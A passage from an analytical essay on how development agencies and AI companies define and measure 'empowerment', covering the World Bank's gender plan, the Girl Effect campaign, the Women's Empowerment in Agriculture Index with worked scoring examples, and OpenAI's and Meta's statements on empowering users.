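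The plan defined economic empowerment as "making markets work for women" and "empowering women to compete in markets". The Bank chose four markets (land, labour, products and finance) because it expected women's productivity and incomes to rise quickly there. Some of the measures would have taken power from other people. A law that lets daughters inherit land leaves less for sons, and a joint title makes it harder for a husband to sell the family's field alone.

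However, the Bank deliberately left out work on education, health and the "family, social, and cultural factors" that keep women out of markets. It accepted that such work had proved effective, but wanted results sooner. The plan therefore didn't cover the customs that kept Bangladeshi borrowers away from the cattle and grain markets.

The Bank expected to spend 24.5 million dollars over four years, about half of it from donor governments:

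| Purpose | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Bringing women into the Bank's economic projects and studies | 7.0 |
| Research, evaluations and statistics | 6.3 |
| About 18 trial projects to help women in markets | 5.5 |
| Publicity and staff training | 3.8 |
| Coordination | 1.9 |

Less than a quarter of the budget was for the trial projects, or roughly 300,000 dollars each, including evaluation. The Bank meant the rest to help change its much larger lending, so the budget alone doesn't show how much women stood to gain. The indicators are more revealing. Staff were to track women's earnings, the number of women with bank loans, and the number of Bank projects that took account of women, but they were not asked to find out who controlled the earnings or the loans.

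### The Girl Effect

The Nike Foundation's campaign concentrated on girls of about 12. *Your Move*, the Girl Effect team's guide for funders, governments and employers, describes that age as a turning point. A poor girl who leaves school may soon be married and pregnant, and will probably pass her poverty on to her children. If she stays in school and starts to earn, her family sees that educating a girl is worthwhile, and other families do the same. The guide advises funders to look for the most vulnerable girls because they will bring the greatest return to their communities. *Galvanising girls for development?* uses the term "smarter economics" for the reasoning that if investing in women is efficient, investing in them younger should be more so.

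Rainmakers TV's *Maria Eitel, Nike Foundation (CGI 2010)*, a summary of the foundation's case, lists several returns:

- A girl with seven or more years of education marries four years later and has 2.2 fewer children.
- When 10 per cent more girls go to secondary school, the country's economy grows by 3 per cent.
- An educated girl who earns an income puts 90 per cent of it into her family, compared with 35 per cent for a boy.

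The last figure is a strange measure of empowerment, because a girl might give her family 90 per cent of her wages out of generosity or because her father takes them. If she gained the power to refuse and kept half for herself, the figure would fall. Like the repayment rate in Bangladesh, it could be highest where girls have least control. The guide says that a girl needs the chance to manage her money, but the percentage doesn't show whether she has it.

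The campaign also estimated the income lost to teenage motherhood in India. According to PBS's *Girl Effect* (2011), each teenage mother could lose up to $100,000 in income over her lifetime, for a total of $383 billion. The total is an upper limit because it multiplies the most that one mother might lose by the number of mothers. It also assumes that nearly four million more women could find well-paid work.

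Nike and the NoVo Foundation, a charity, paid for the campaign. The Nike Foundation had $55 million in projects for girls, and the guide invited other donors to invest in thirteen programmes. BRAC wanted $11 million to offer loans, training and safe meeting places to up to 80,000 girls in Bangladesh. TechnoServe, an NGO that supports small businesses, wanted $3 million to train 3,000 girls in Kenyan slums. Tostan, a Senegalese NGO, wanted $5 million for 200 villages, where men, women and children would discuss human rights, child marriage and genital cutting.

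These programmes were more varied than the slogans. Tostan asked whole villages to change their customs. In an earlier BRAC programme, participants were found to be more likely than other girls to use their loans themselves instead of giving the money to brothers or fathers. The guide also asks governments whether girls can inherit land and how many people they have prosecuted for arranging child marriages. Yet it blames nobody for girls' exclusion. It says "There is no plot against adolescent girls" and calls them "simply invisible", which makes noticing them the remedy.

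### Does empowering women pay?

Advocates of smart economics and the Girl Effect argue that investing in women raises growth and makes children healthier and better educated, and that institutions fund what shows returns. They conclude that the business case is the best route to equality. This conclusion also assumes, without stating it, that whatever brings the highest returns will be what equality requires.

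*Women Empowerment and Economic Development* (Duflo, 2012) reviews the evidence on whether growth makes women more equal and whether empowering women produces growth. Esther Duflo, one of the economists who studied India's council quotas, used "empowerment" to mean better access to health, education, earnings, rights and political participation.

Growth does help women. In India, girls' death rates rise relative to boys' during droughts, but not in families with assets they can sell. When China's reforms allowed farmers to grow cash crops, more girls survived in regions suited to tea, which women have an advantage in picking. But growth alone did not remove prejudice against women as leaders.

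The evidence that empowering women helps development is mixed. Educated mothers tend to have healthier children, but they tend to come from richer families and marry richer, more progressive men. To separate the effect of schooling from these advantages, researchers used Indonesia's school-building programme of the 1970s, which reached some regions and age groups before others. Couples had fewer children when the wife was more educated, as the Nike Foundation would have predicted, but their infants were no less likely to die. A similar study in Taiwan found that fathers' schooling helped children survive about as much as mothers'.

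Women also spent money differently from men, but not always in ways that helped children more. After apartheid, South Africa extended generous old-age pensions to its black population. Young girls grew taller if they lived with a grandmother who received one, but a man's pension had no such effect. Boys did not benefit from a grandmother's pension, and another study found that teenagers were more likely to be in school when a man in the household qualified for the pension than when a woman did.

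Tests with small businesses were more discouraging. Researchers in Sri Lanka gave grants to randomly chosen shops and workshops. Men's businesses earned about 5 per cent a month on the money, while women's earned essentially nothing. In Ahmedabad, India, business training raised incomes among upper-caste Hindu women but not among Muslim women, who had the least freedom to move around. This suggests that the Bank's plan left out some of the customs that determine whether its training and credit raise women's incomes.

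Some inequality clearly wastes resources. In Burkina Faso, husbands and wives farm separate plots, and most of the fertilizer goes on the men's. Families could grow about 6 per cent more by spreading the same fertilizer and labour more evenly. They don't, partly because a wife who lets her husband farm her land may lose it to him. Giving her secure property rights could make the whole family better off.

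Duflo concluded that the links in both directions are real but probably too weak to sustain themselves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new policy improves women's position by 10 points, and the resulting growth improves it by another 4. If each later improvement is also 40 per cent of the one before, the next two are 1.6 and 0.64, and the total never reaches 17. Women are better off, but if equality was 50 points away, they will not reach it without more policies. For the process to continue unaided, each improvement would have to produce another at least as large.

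Duflo argued that equality would therefore need support "for its own sake", perhaps for a very long time. She also said that some of this support disadvantages men, since a man cannot hold a council seat reserved for a woman. Batliwala had reached much the same conclusion from her work with activists.

The Sri Lankan grants show how a funder with only the business case for supporting women can lose its reason to support them. Two foundations might have described their work identically before seeing the results. Afterwards, the one that wanted the highest profit per dollar would give the grants to men, while the one that wanted women to have businesses of their own would try to find out what was holding the women back.

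### Did the business case win support?

Advocates could reply that arguments from justice had not persuaded the institutions with the money. The World Bank's *What did the WBG Gender Action Plan (2007 - 2010) achieve?* (2011) describes how hard it had been to interest mainstream staff in gender, and presents the plan as a way to make engineers, lawyers and economists care. By then the Bank was preparing the first *World Development Report* devoted entirely to gender. Donors had also made gender equality a special theme of a three-year, $49.3 billion funding round for the arm of the Bank that serves the poorest countries, though the Bank did not say how much of that total would go to women.

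Even critics accept some of this. According to *Neoliberalism with a feminist face*, development agencies had struggled to keep their promises on gender, and the plan suggested that the Bank was at last determined to do so. The Bank also gave reasons beyond the business case. Duflo noted that the 2012 *World Development Report* mostly treated equality as desirable in itself. Some staff may have come to the subject through the economic argument.

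Some of the work with girls succeeded too. BRAC ran clubs for teenage girls that combined job training with education about sex and relationships, and researchers tested them in a randomized trial in Uganda. Four years later, teenage pregnancy was about a third lower in communities with clubs, and fewer girls reported having had sex against their will. This is good evidence that girls gained more say over what happens to their bodies. BRAC concluded on its blog that "the girl effect is real", but the trial measured gains to the girls and could not show that the wider economy grew as a result.

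Rosalind Eyben, a development researcher who had worked for several UN organizations, doubted that the strategy was working. In her 2008 article *Making women work for development*, she pointed out that the Bank's plan stressed women's access to land, but the overview of its new report on agriculture did not mention the subject. Ministers and presidents spoke at length about growth but said little or nothing about women. Eyben feared that feminists inside the agencies had quietly dropped the goal of social transformation and received nothing in return. She argued that political pressure changes policy more than technical arguments do.

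The Bank's later report and funding theme suggest that Eyben was too pessimistic about attention, at least within the Bank. They don't show whether the business case made the difference, because the plan also had its own budget and the support of the Bank's president, and nobody tested a campaign for women's rights with the same advantages.

### Whose work, and for whose benefit?

Eyben's title says that women are being made to work for development "again". Chant and Sweetman (2012), in *Fixing women or fixing the world?*, likewise call smart economics a direct descendant of the 1980s efficiency approach that Moser described. They warn against confusing empowering individual women with ending discrimination against women as a group. Suppose a bank lends to a thousand promising businesswomen in a country where only sons can inherit land. They may all prosper while the law stays the same, and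 the women who never qualified for a loan gain nothing.

The Bank's plan included reform of inheritance laws, so it aimed to change not only women but also the rules they lived under. It was more vulnerable to Eyben's objection about unpaid work. It included affordable day care to free women for the market, but nothing to get men to do more at home. If a mother takes a paid job and her daughter takes over the housework, as in Guayaquil, the family's income and the return on the investment both rise.

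Chant and Sweetman accept that the language of smart economics is strategically attractive. But they worry that feminists who adopt it must work with organizations whose aims are fundamentally different, and may help recreate the problems they set out to solve.

Kathryn Moeller, an education researcher, studied one such alliance from the inside. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, she spent a year in Rio de Janeiro interviewing people and observing NGOs that the Nike Foundation paid to work with girls. For her book, *The Gender Effect* (2018), she also did fieldwork at the foundation and, as Giving Compass reports, at the Clinton Global Initiative, a forum for donors and companies where she helped organize a session.

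Moeller argues that corporate money for girls hides the historical and structural causes of poverty. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, this money also depoliticizes women's and girls' demands for fair labour practices. Labour practices are an awkward subject for Nike, which protesters attacked in the 1990s over conditions for the workers, many of them young women, in the factories that made its shoes.

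The campaign's own guide supports part of her argument. Its checklist for private employers, which also covers their suppliers, includes equal pay for men and women, sexual harassment, secure dormitories and training in workers' rights. These would matter a great deal to a young factory worker. But the checklist has no question about whether she can join a union or bargain over her wages, so a company could do well on it while keeping full control of what it paid.

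A year of observation can show what programmes teach girls and what they leave out. It is harder to show that the programmes weakened demands for better pay, because that depends on what the girls would have done otherwise. The teenagers in Rio might not have organized against anyone without the programmes, and some might have used the confidence they gained to organize later.

### Did the agencies remove power or promote another kind?

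Batliwala thinks governments and donors removed from empowerment whatever threatened the existing order, whereas Biewener and Bacqué think mainstream programmes promote their own kind of power. In these programmes, a woman learns to treat her skills, savings and confidence as assets to invest, and to see the lack of a decent job as a problem she could solve by starting a business. The political theorist Wendy Brown, whom they quote, says such a citizen chooses cleverly among the available options but does not join others to change them.

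Biewener and Bacqué describe two views of empowerment among the Bank's staff. Some valued it for its contribution to growth. Others drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who regards development as the expansion of people's freedom. This second group valued women's choices for their own sake and recognized that unfair rules limit those choices. But both groups mainly wanted to increase what individuals could do.

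A trial could help distinguish this reading from Batliwala's. Researchers would offer some women business training, help others form sanghas that set their own goals, and do neither for the rest. A few years later, the researchers would ask all the women whether they had started businesses or bargained with traders, whether they had joined others in confronting an employer or an official, and why they thought some of their neighbours were poor.

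If such programmes change little, as Batliwala argues, the trained women should resemble women who received nothing. If Biewener and Bacqué are right, the trained women should be more enterprising, more inclined to see poverty as a matter of individual effort, and less willing to act together. Neither account would fit if training made women both more enterprising and more willing to confront people in power.

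Existing studies provide only suggestive evidence. The microcredit trials mostly found no change in women's power at home, which supports Batliwala's account. But Pradan's savings groups in India led more women to attend village assemblies, which neither account would predict. Women who borrow alone may not learn the same lessons as women who save together, even if an agency describes both programmes in the same words. Few studies have asked participants why they think people are poor, though Biewener and Bacqué's theory depends heavily on the answer.

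### The Bank's targets for 2030

The Bank's current gender strategy, for 2024 to 2030, is broader than the 2006 plan. Its objectives are to end gender-based violence and improve health and education, to expand women's economic opportunities, and to engage women as leaders. In 2024 the Bank also set three numerical targets for 2030:

- 300 million more women using broadband internet
- 250 million women receiving social protection, such as cash transfers
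- 80 million more women and women-led businesses receiving capital

None of these three targets concerns who makes decisions, so a woman in Bangladesh whose husband took her whole loan would count toward the third. The strategy's objectives on violence and leadership come closest to the activists' meaning of empowerment, but the targets measure neither.

The targets measure access, but more access can leave women with less control over their money. In an experiment in Kenya that Duflo describes, the economist Simone Schaner opened bank accounts for men and women and gave some of them a free cash card, which made withdrawals cheaper and easier. Men with a card used their accounts more, but women with a card used theirs less, especially if they had little bargaining power at home. This was apparently because the card made it easier for their husbands to take the money.

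## Measuring empowerment with an index: women in agriculture

The World Bank's targets for 2030 leave out who makes the decisions, but development agencies have a way to measure this. In 2012 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative and the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). The index turns interviews with women and men in farming areas into a single score between zero and one. It shows far more about women's control than loan repayments did, and it is probably the closest development practice has come to the formal measures of human power that some AI researchers propose. But a woman's score can stay the same while she loses a good deal of power to her husband, and an agency can raise a whole village's score without anyone giving up power.

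### Ten indicators and a pass mark

USAID commissioned the index to track Feed the Future, the US government's programme against global hunger. According to IFPRI's *Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (2012), the programme itself chose the five areas of life, or domains, that the index covers. IFPRI designed and ran the first surveys, and the Oxford researchers adapted a poverty measure that counts how many things on a fixed list a person lacks.

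Interviewers question the main female and the main male decision-maker in each household separately and in private, which can be delicate to arrange. The *Instructional Guide on the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Malapit and colleagues, 2013) suggests that in very conservative areas the survey team might tell community leaders that it wants to help women "better fulfill their roles as mothers".

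| Domain | Indicator | What a person needs to pass | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Input in decisions | Some say in at least two kinds of farming decision | 1/10 |
| | Autonomy | In at least one area of farming, acts more from her own values than from fear or to please others | 1/10 |
| Resources | Ownership | Owns, alone or jointly, something more than poultry, hand tools or small household goods | 1/15 |
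| | Buying and selling | A say in buying, selling or giving away a farm asset | 1/15 |
| | Credit | Took part in at least one decision about a loan | 1/15 |
| Income | Control over its use | Some say in how to use income from at least one activity | 1/5 |
| Leadership | Group membership | Belongs to at least one group | 1/10 |
| | Speaking in public | Can do so for at least one purpose, even with great difficulty | 1/10 |
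| Time | Workload | Worked no more than 10.5 hours the day before | 1/10 |
| | Leisure | Rates her satisfaction with it at 5 or more out of 10 | 1/10 |

A woman either passes or fails each indicator, and her score is the sum of the weights of those she passes. If it reaches 80 per cent, the index classes her as empowered. Three formulas then turn the individual scores into one number for the area:

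- The five-domain score is E + (1 − E) × A, where E is the share of women who are empowered and A is the average score of the rest.
- The gender parity score is 1 − (P × G), where P is the share of women without parity and G is the average percentage by which their scores fall short of the men's. A woman has parity if she is empowered or scores at least as high as the man in her household.
- The index is 0.9 × the five-domain score + 0.1 × the parity score.

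Under the first formula, an agency gets credit for helping women even if they remain below 80 per cent, so it has less reason to concentrate on those just below that threshold. The comparison with men makes up only a tenth of the index.

### A village of ten women

For the parity score, an empowered man is counted as scoring exactly 80 per cent, even if his actual score is higher.

| Women | Score of each | Husband's score | Shortfall |
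|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 80% or more | Any | None |
| One | 70% | 70% | None |
| One | 70% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Two | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 80% | 37.5% |

Four of the ten women are empowered, and the other six average 60 per cent, so the five-domain score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Five women lack parity, with an average shortfall of 27.5 per cent, so the parity score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.8625. The index for the village is 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.8625, or about 0.77.

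The fifth woman has parity only because her husband scores as badly as she does. If the sixth woman's husband left his only group and his score fell to 70 per cent, she would also reach parity without having gained anything.

One of the four empowered women, whom we will call Salma, runs a farm with her husband. They grow vegetables to eat and jute to sell, and they keep goats. She has a full say in all of it. She fails only on workload, because she works 11 hours a day, and her score is therefore 90 per cent.

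In the year before the interviewers come back, her husband starts to hit her when she disagrees with him, and she stops arguing. He decides everything about the jute and keeps the money. She agrees to take out a loan, and he spends it.

Salma still has some say over the vegetables and the goats, enough to pass on production and income. She owns the goats jointly and helped choose a new one. She passes on credit because she took part in the decision to borrow. Many of the Bangladeshi women whose husbands took their loans might have passed for the same reason. She still belongs to a savings group and can speak at a village meeting, though with great difficulty. Her satisfaction with her leisure has dropped from 8 to 5, which is still a pass.

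The autonomy indicator should pick up her fear, since it includes a statement about getting into trouble if she acted differently. She rates three statements from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true). Her score is three times her answer about following her own values, minus twice her answer about trouble, minus her answer about what others think. On the goats, she says it is always true that she does what she thinks right (4), somewhat true that she would otherwise get into trouble (3), and not very true that she worries what others think (2). Her score is 12 − 6 − 2 = 4. Anything above 1 is a pass, and she needs to pass in only one area of farming.

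Several of Salma's answers are worse than before, but none has fallen below a pass mark, so she scores 90 per cent again and the village still scores 0.77. Low pass marks are useful for separating women who have some say from women who have none, but much less useful for detecting that a woman who had a lot of power has lost most of it.

### What the first surveys found

In late 2011 IFPRI tested the survey on 450 households in Bangladesh and 350 each in Guatemala and Uganda. The results describe only the districts surveyed.

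| | Bangladesh | Guatemala | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who were empowered | 31.9% | 22.8% | 37.3% |
| Average score of the other women | 60.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| Five-domain score | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.777 |
| Women with parity | 59.8% | 35.8% | 54.4% |
| Gender parity score | 0.899 | 0.813 | 0.898 |
| Index | 0.749 | 0.692 | 0.789 |

The pilots gave some support to Batliwala's view that income and schooling are not enough. In Bangladesh, 45 per cent of women in the richest fifth of households were empowered, compared with 16 per cent in the poorest fifth. Wealth helped, but most of the richest women still fell short, as did 73 per cent of the richest women in Guatemala. An agency that measured only income would have misjudged many of these women. Finishing primary school made almost no difference in Bangladesh, though it made a difference in the other two countries.

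In Bangladesh, 49 per cent of men said they were uncomfortable speaking in public, compared with 32 per cent of women. Interviewing men as well was useful because researchers with data only on women might have attributed the women's discomfort to their sex.

The index also showed which problems needed different remedies. In the part of northern Ghana that Feed the Future covered, 62 per cent of women were not yet empowered and lacked access to credit or a say over it. Credit was also the men's biggest problem, so more lenders might help both. But more lenders would do little about women's lack of say over buying or selling farm assets. Fifty-eight per cent of women were not yet empowered and lacked that say, compared with under 5 per cent of men.

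### From a measure to a target

Feed the Future planned to use the index in all 19 of its focus countries to judge its programmes and decide what to do next. *Measuring Progress Toward Empowerment* (Malapit, Sproule and colleagues, 2014) reported the first full results, from 13 of those countries. The most common obstacles for women were lack of credit, too much work and too few groups to belong to. The report suggested using the results to choose the activities that would do most for the programme's goals.

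Feed the Future's goals, which the women being surveyed did not set, were to reduce hunger and poverty. The programme listed the index as one sign of "inclusive agriculture sector growth", and the team had picked survey questions partly for their potential to register the programme's effects. This is reasonable for a monitoring tool, but it made the index less likely to include kinds of power that the programme wasn't trying to change.

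Alkire and colleagues' guide encouraged USAID's country offices to set targets, such as a 10 per cent rise in the five-domain score. In the invented village, that would mean raising the score from 0.76 to 0.836. Suppose the six women below 80 per cent belong to no group, and the local office signs each of them up for one, such as a burial society. If they take an active part, each woman gains 10 points, which lifts two of them to 80 per cent. Six women now count as empowered, the other four average 65 per cent, and the five-domain score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.86. The office has beaten its target without any husband, trader or official giving up anything.

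Joining a group can be the start of real power, as it was for many members of Pradan's savings groups in India. But the index would count the gain on the day the women joined, whatever the group went on to do. Tavenner and Crane (2022), in *Hitting the target and missing the point*, warn that measures chosen by outsiders can undermine deeper change while making a programme appear to meet its "gender targets". The calculation shows how that could happen, but it doesn't show that any USAID office did it.

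Cambodia had the highest score of the 13 countries, 0.98, with 93 per cent of women empowered. It was also the only one where the survey left out the questions on speaking in public, because its organizers considered them culturally inappropriate. One of those questions asks whether a woman would feel comfortable protesting when officials misbehave. The omission cannot explain the whole score, because a woman can fail one indicator of that weight and still reach the 80 per cent needed to count as empowered.

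### What participation leaves out

Buisson, Clement and Leder (2022) argue in *Women's empowerment and the will to change* that the index largely reflects an "apolitical framing" of empowerment. The index records whether a woman takes part in decisions, but not whether she thinks the arrangement is unjust or wants to change it, so a woman who is content with little say can get the same score as one who has given up asking for more.

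They tested this in western Nepal, where they interviewed 600 women and added questions about awareness of gender inequality and willingness to change things. Women who were more aware, and women who already had more say, were more willing to seek further power in some domains but not all. This fits Freire's idea that people must recognize an injustice before they act on it. But women who want more say may not get it, and awareness might be a result of women's efforts to change things as well as a cause.

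The index has one question about fear, in the autonomy indicator. IFPRI later made a shorter version for users who found the original too long. That version dropped three indicators (autonomy, speaking in public, and buying and selling assets), which included the questions that came closest to the subject of conflict.

Joint decisions are also difficult to measure. The index gives a decision that a couple make together the same credit as one the woman makes alone, which avoids the bias toward independent wives in the scales that researchers used in Bangladesh. But *Measuring Women's Empowerment in Agriculture* (Quisumbing, Cole and colleagues, 2023) cites research in Uganda where the meaning of "joint" ranged from discussing a decision to merely hearing about it, sometimes afterwards. A wife whose husband tells her he has sold the cow may therefore give the same answer as one who argued with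 him for a week and changed his mind. Quisumbing and colleagues, several of whom work on the index, also point out that the decisions it covers may not be the ones a woman cares about. For example, questions about crops or credit would not have uncovered the wish for a cremation ground.

Standard questions can fit a place badly, too. Gupta, Vemireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting the Women's empowerment in agriculture index to specific country context*, found that surveys in nine countries had used the same list of farm activities. When they surveyed 3,600 households in four Indian districts, they dropped fishing, which was not a livelihood there, and added the gathering of forest produce, which mattered in two of the districts. They also required a woman to own farmland, alone or jointly, while the short version of the index accepted other assets. Their results differed significantly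 from the short version's in every district. The adapted index fits these districts better, but its results cannot be compared with those from Ghana or Nepal.

More recent evidence from Uganda seems to support the case for local questions. *Measuring Women's Economic Empowerment* (2026), from BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University, reports on women customers of the lender FINCA. Most of the best-known measures of economic empowerment were unrelated to how the women saved, while measures that the researchers developed locally were more closely related. But the study did not test the agriculture index, and saving is a doubtful test of power, because a woman may save either because she controls her income or because she fears she may need to leave.

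### The revised index

IFPRI's researchers accepted several of these criticisms. For a new version meant for individual projects, they worked with 13 agricultural projects in Africa and South Asia, among them projects run with BRAC and Pradan. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, describe the result. It has 12 equally weighted indicators, and a woman must pass nine of them to count as empowered. The researchers grouped the indicators under power within, power to and power with, three of the four kinds of power that Rowlands distinguished. Group membership stayed, and five indicators were new:

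- **Respect in the household.** A woman and another member of her household, usually her husband, respect each other most of the time. She also trusts him and feels comfortable disagreeing with him most of the time.
- **Attitudes to violence.** She believes a husband is not justified in hitting his wife in any of five situations, such as when she argues with him, refuses sex or burns the food.
- **Self-efficacy.** She believes she can reach her goals.
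- **Freedom of movement.** She regularly visits places such as the market, her relatives or a health clinic.
- **Influential groups.** She is active in a group that has at least a moderate influence on the community.

The revision also raised some pass marks. To meet them, a woman now needs a say in every farm activity she takes part in and in how to use the income from each.

This version could have detected what happened to Salma. Suppose she passed 11 of the 12 indicators in the first year, again failing only on workload. In the second year she also fails on farm decisions and income, because her husband has taken over the jute, and on respect, because she no longer dares to disagree with him. She passes eight, or 67 per cent, and the index no longer counts her as empowered. But the index covers her views on violence, not whether anyone has hit her. If her husband had hit her without taking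 over the jute, she might have failed only on respect and workload. With ten passes, she would still have counted as empowered.

Early surveys suggest that the additions measure something new. In data from five of the projects, covering about 11,500 women and 10,700 men, 16 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men counted as empowered. Freedom of movement, which the original index did not measure, was one of the two indicators with the widest gap between women and men. Women were also more likely than men to think that a husband could be justified in hitting his wife. This is the internalized control that Rowlands described, which questions about crops and loans would not have revealed.

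In interviews during the revision, a woman in Tanzania said she was worried about making decisions because her husband might beat her. Women in Ghana said privately that they wanted more say but did not want to decide alone, in case something went wrong.

The researchers left out the fourth kind of power, power over, because people in the villages saw it as coercive. Reducing other people's power over women was central to what the activists wanted, though it makes sense not to reward women for dominating others. The revised index still mostly measures what happens inside the household. When a landlord lost his eviction case to an Indian women's collective, the index would at most have recorded that the women belonged to an influential group.

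### After USAID

In 2025 the US government dismantled USAID, which had commissioned the index. Food Tank's opinion piece *Why Gender Equality Is the Key to Healthy Diets for Everyone* (2025) says that 95 per cent of the agency's projects abruptly lost their funding and that the administration removed the concepts of diversity, equity and inclusion from programmes it supported. Women in Feed the Future's districts had no more say in these decisions than Mahila Samakhya's members had in its closure.

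The index survived because it had spread well beyond USAID. IFPRI's *Women's Empowerment Measurement Tools* (2025) counts 280 organizations in 69 countries that have used it, up from 86 in 53 countries in 2019. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, has a version for its own impact surveys. *Leveraging the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI)* (Chai and Lam 2026) reports that IFPRI was still teaching the index to university students in Washington in November 2025. But the count of 280 includes every organization that has ever used the index, so it doesn't show how many can still afford to run the survey.

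IFPRI is now promoting a shorter survey, which it launched in 2023 for governments to include in their national statistics. It takes less than 15 minutes, compared with 30 to 40 minutes per person for the original. IFPRI's *Applying the Women's Empowerment Metric in National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)* describes 12 indicators in four domains, which IFPRI and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization presented at the United Nations in March 2025. If governments adopt the survey, the figures will depend less on whether one foreign donor stays interested.

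For projects on climate change, *Leveraging project insights to strengthen WEAI* (Koxha, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends flexible questions, more attention to collective action, and interviews that let people explain local conditions. These changes would meet more of the critics' objections, but they take time and skilled staff, which aid cuts make harder to pay for. The short survey therefore seems more likely to spread. In fifteen minutes, an interviewer can ask Salma whether she has a say over the goats but probably can't find out why she stopped arguing about the jute.

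## AI companies' promise to empower everyone

Interviewers for the agriculture index at least ask women whether they have a say in decisions. AI companies now promise to empower billions of people, but the few figures they offer mostly measure how much people use AI and what they get done with it. People can do a good deal with a chatbot that they could not do before, including standing up to a landlord or a doctor, so it would be partly unfair to say that the companies confuse power with access to a chatbot. But OpenAI and Meta also claim that giving everyone access will keep power from concentrating, and access alone does not guarantee that.

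### Six statements

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published four of the main statements. Fidji Simo wrote the earliest, *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (2025), shortly before she took charge of the company's applications. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) followed in January. In April the chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (2026), and in June he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out a plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026).

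The other two come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed both. He published *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 and the much longer *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is more capable than people.

| Statement | Who is to gain power, and over what | By what means | What the company counts |
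|---|---|---|---|
| Simo, July 2025 | Everyone, over their own decisions, health, work and time | Cheap AI that is easy to use | Learning gains, user surveys, speed of starting a business |
| Meta, July 2025 | Individuals, over their own lives and projects | A personal superintelligence for each | Nothing |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | People and businesses, over their work and opportunities | A free version with advertising, and adaptable tools | Computing power that "power users" consume |
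| Altman, April 2026 | Users, over their own goals; society, over key decisions about AI | Products with few restrictions; "democratic processes" | Nothing |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Everyone on Earth, over whatever they choose | A "personal AGI", meaning a very capable general-purpose AI | Nothing about users |
| Meta, August 2026 | Individuals, relative to companies and governments | Free or cheap agents, and some models that anyone can download | Nothing about users |

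Simo names six "keys to empowerment": knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time and support. Rich people already buy most of these from tutors, assistants and coaches. When Simo had a chronic illness that her doctors could not explain well, she hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology. She wants AI to do this for people who can't afford a tutor. A patient who understands her test results can argue with a doctor who dismisses her, so such knowledge sometimes changes who has power over whom.

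Simo's example about time is less convincing. She used to run Instacart, whose customers pay someone else to do their grocery shopping, and she says it gives millions of families hours back each week. She does not say what the people who do the shopping gain or lose. The mother in Ann Ferguson's example also found time for a career by hiring a domestic worker. Simo also predicts that people will start businesses "without waiting for permission, capital, or credentials" and that companies will hire fewer people, so the same person could gain power as a founder and lose it as an employee.

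OpenAI's January statement is about a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what most people get out of it. As evidence, OpenAI reports that a typical "power user" of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. It adds that power users apply more advanced features to more kinds of task, and so can produce more economically valuable work. That may well be true, but computing power has the same weakness as a measure that loan repayments had in Bangladesh. People's use of it would rise if they were getting more done, but also if they were handing over decisions they used to make themselves.

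The idea of an overhang also suggests that people lack power because they don't use AI enough. Tania Li noticed that development experts tended to define problems to fit the tools they had, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to do the same.

In April, Altman listed "democratization" and "empowerment" as separate principles. Empowerment means letting users pursue their own goals with as much freedom as OpenAI can reasonably allow. Democratization includes ensuring that AI labs don't make the key decisions about AI alone. Batliwala and the activists she worked with would have considered a share in those decisions a large part of empowerment.

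Altman also writes that OpenAI may one day have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", by which he means society's defences against dangers such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. This is sensible, since a chatbot should not help people make pathogens. But on this point he promises only that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why it changes its principles. The oldest meaning of "empower", in which an authority gives people power and can take it back, fits this arrangement better than the activists' meaning.

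### Does access give people power?

Someone who knew the history of empowerment in development could make the following argument against the companies:

1. They treat having power as having access to their products.
2. Access to a product leaves the company in charge of the decisions about it.
3. They therefore promise more power than they hand over.

AI companies' leaders treat power as more than access to AI. Altman writes that democratic decisions are needed "in addition to giving everyone access to AI". Altman and Pachocki want public oversight and an international organization through which countries could slow AI development when necessary. Zuckerberg writes about a balance of power and wants individuals to be able to check companies and governments. This is closer to the activists' concerns than most of what the World Bank wrote about poverty, because it treats power as something that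 some people have over others.

Still, the companies describe access in far more detail than anything else. Altman does not say which decisions the public should make, or how it should make them. OpenAI's three main goals in June were to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone a personal AGI. None would give the public a say in how OpenAI develops AI.

Giving people access to AI mostly leaves the decisions with the company. A shopkeeper who runs her business with a free chatbot decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers, but the company decides what to charge, which advertisements she sees, what the chatbot refuses to do, and when to replace the version she is used to. She can switch to a competitor, which limits how badly the company can treat her, but she has no vote on those decisions.

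Models that people can download and run themselves are the main exception. On the day Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, that works on a personal computer. Once the shopkeeper has a copy, Meta can't raise the price or take it away, so she has gained control as well as access. But Meta still chooses which models to release, and Zuckerberg commits only to releasing "some".

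Meta has also given its board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to check each release against them. Zuckerberg says no one, including him, should make such decisions alone. But he describes Meta as "a founder-controlled company", which usually means the founder can choose the directors.

*The Right to AI* (2025) proposes a much larger transfer, arguing that communities should set AI's priorities and limits. It warns against "participation-washing", in which an organization consults people without giving them a real say. The Ugandan planning meeting was much like this. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how people in different countries regard AI ethics, participants thought AI could empower communities mainly when the communities helped shape it.

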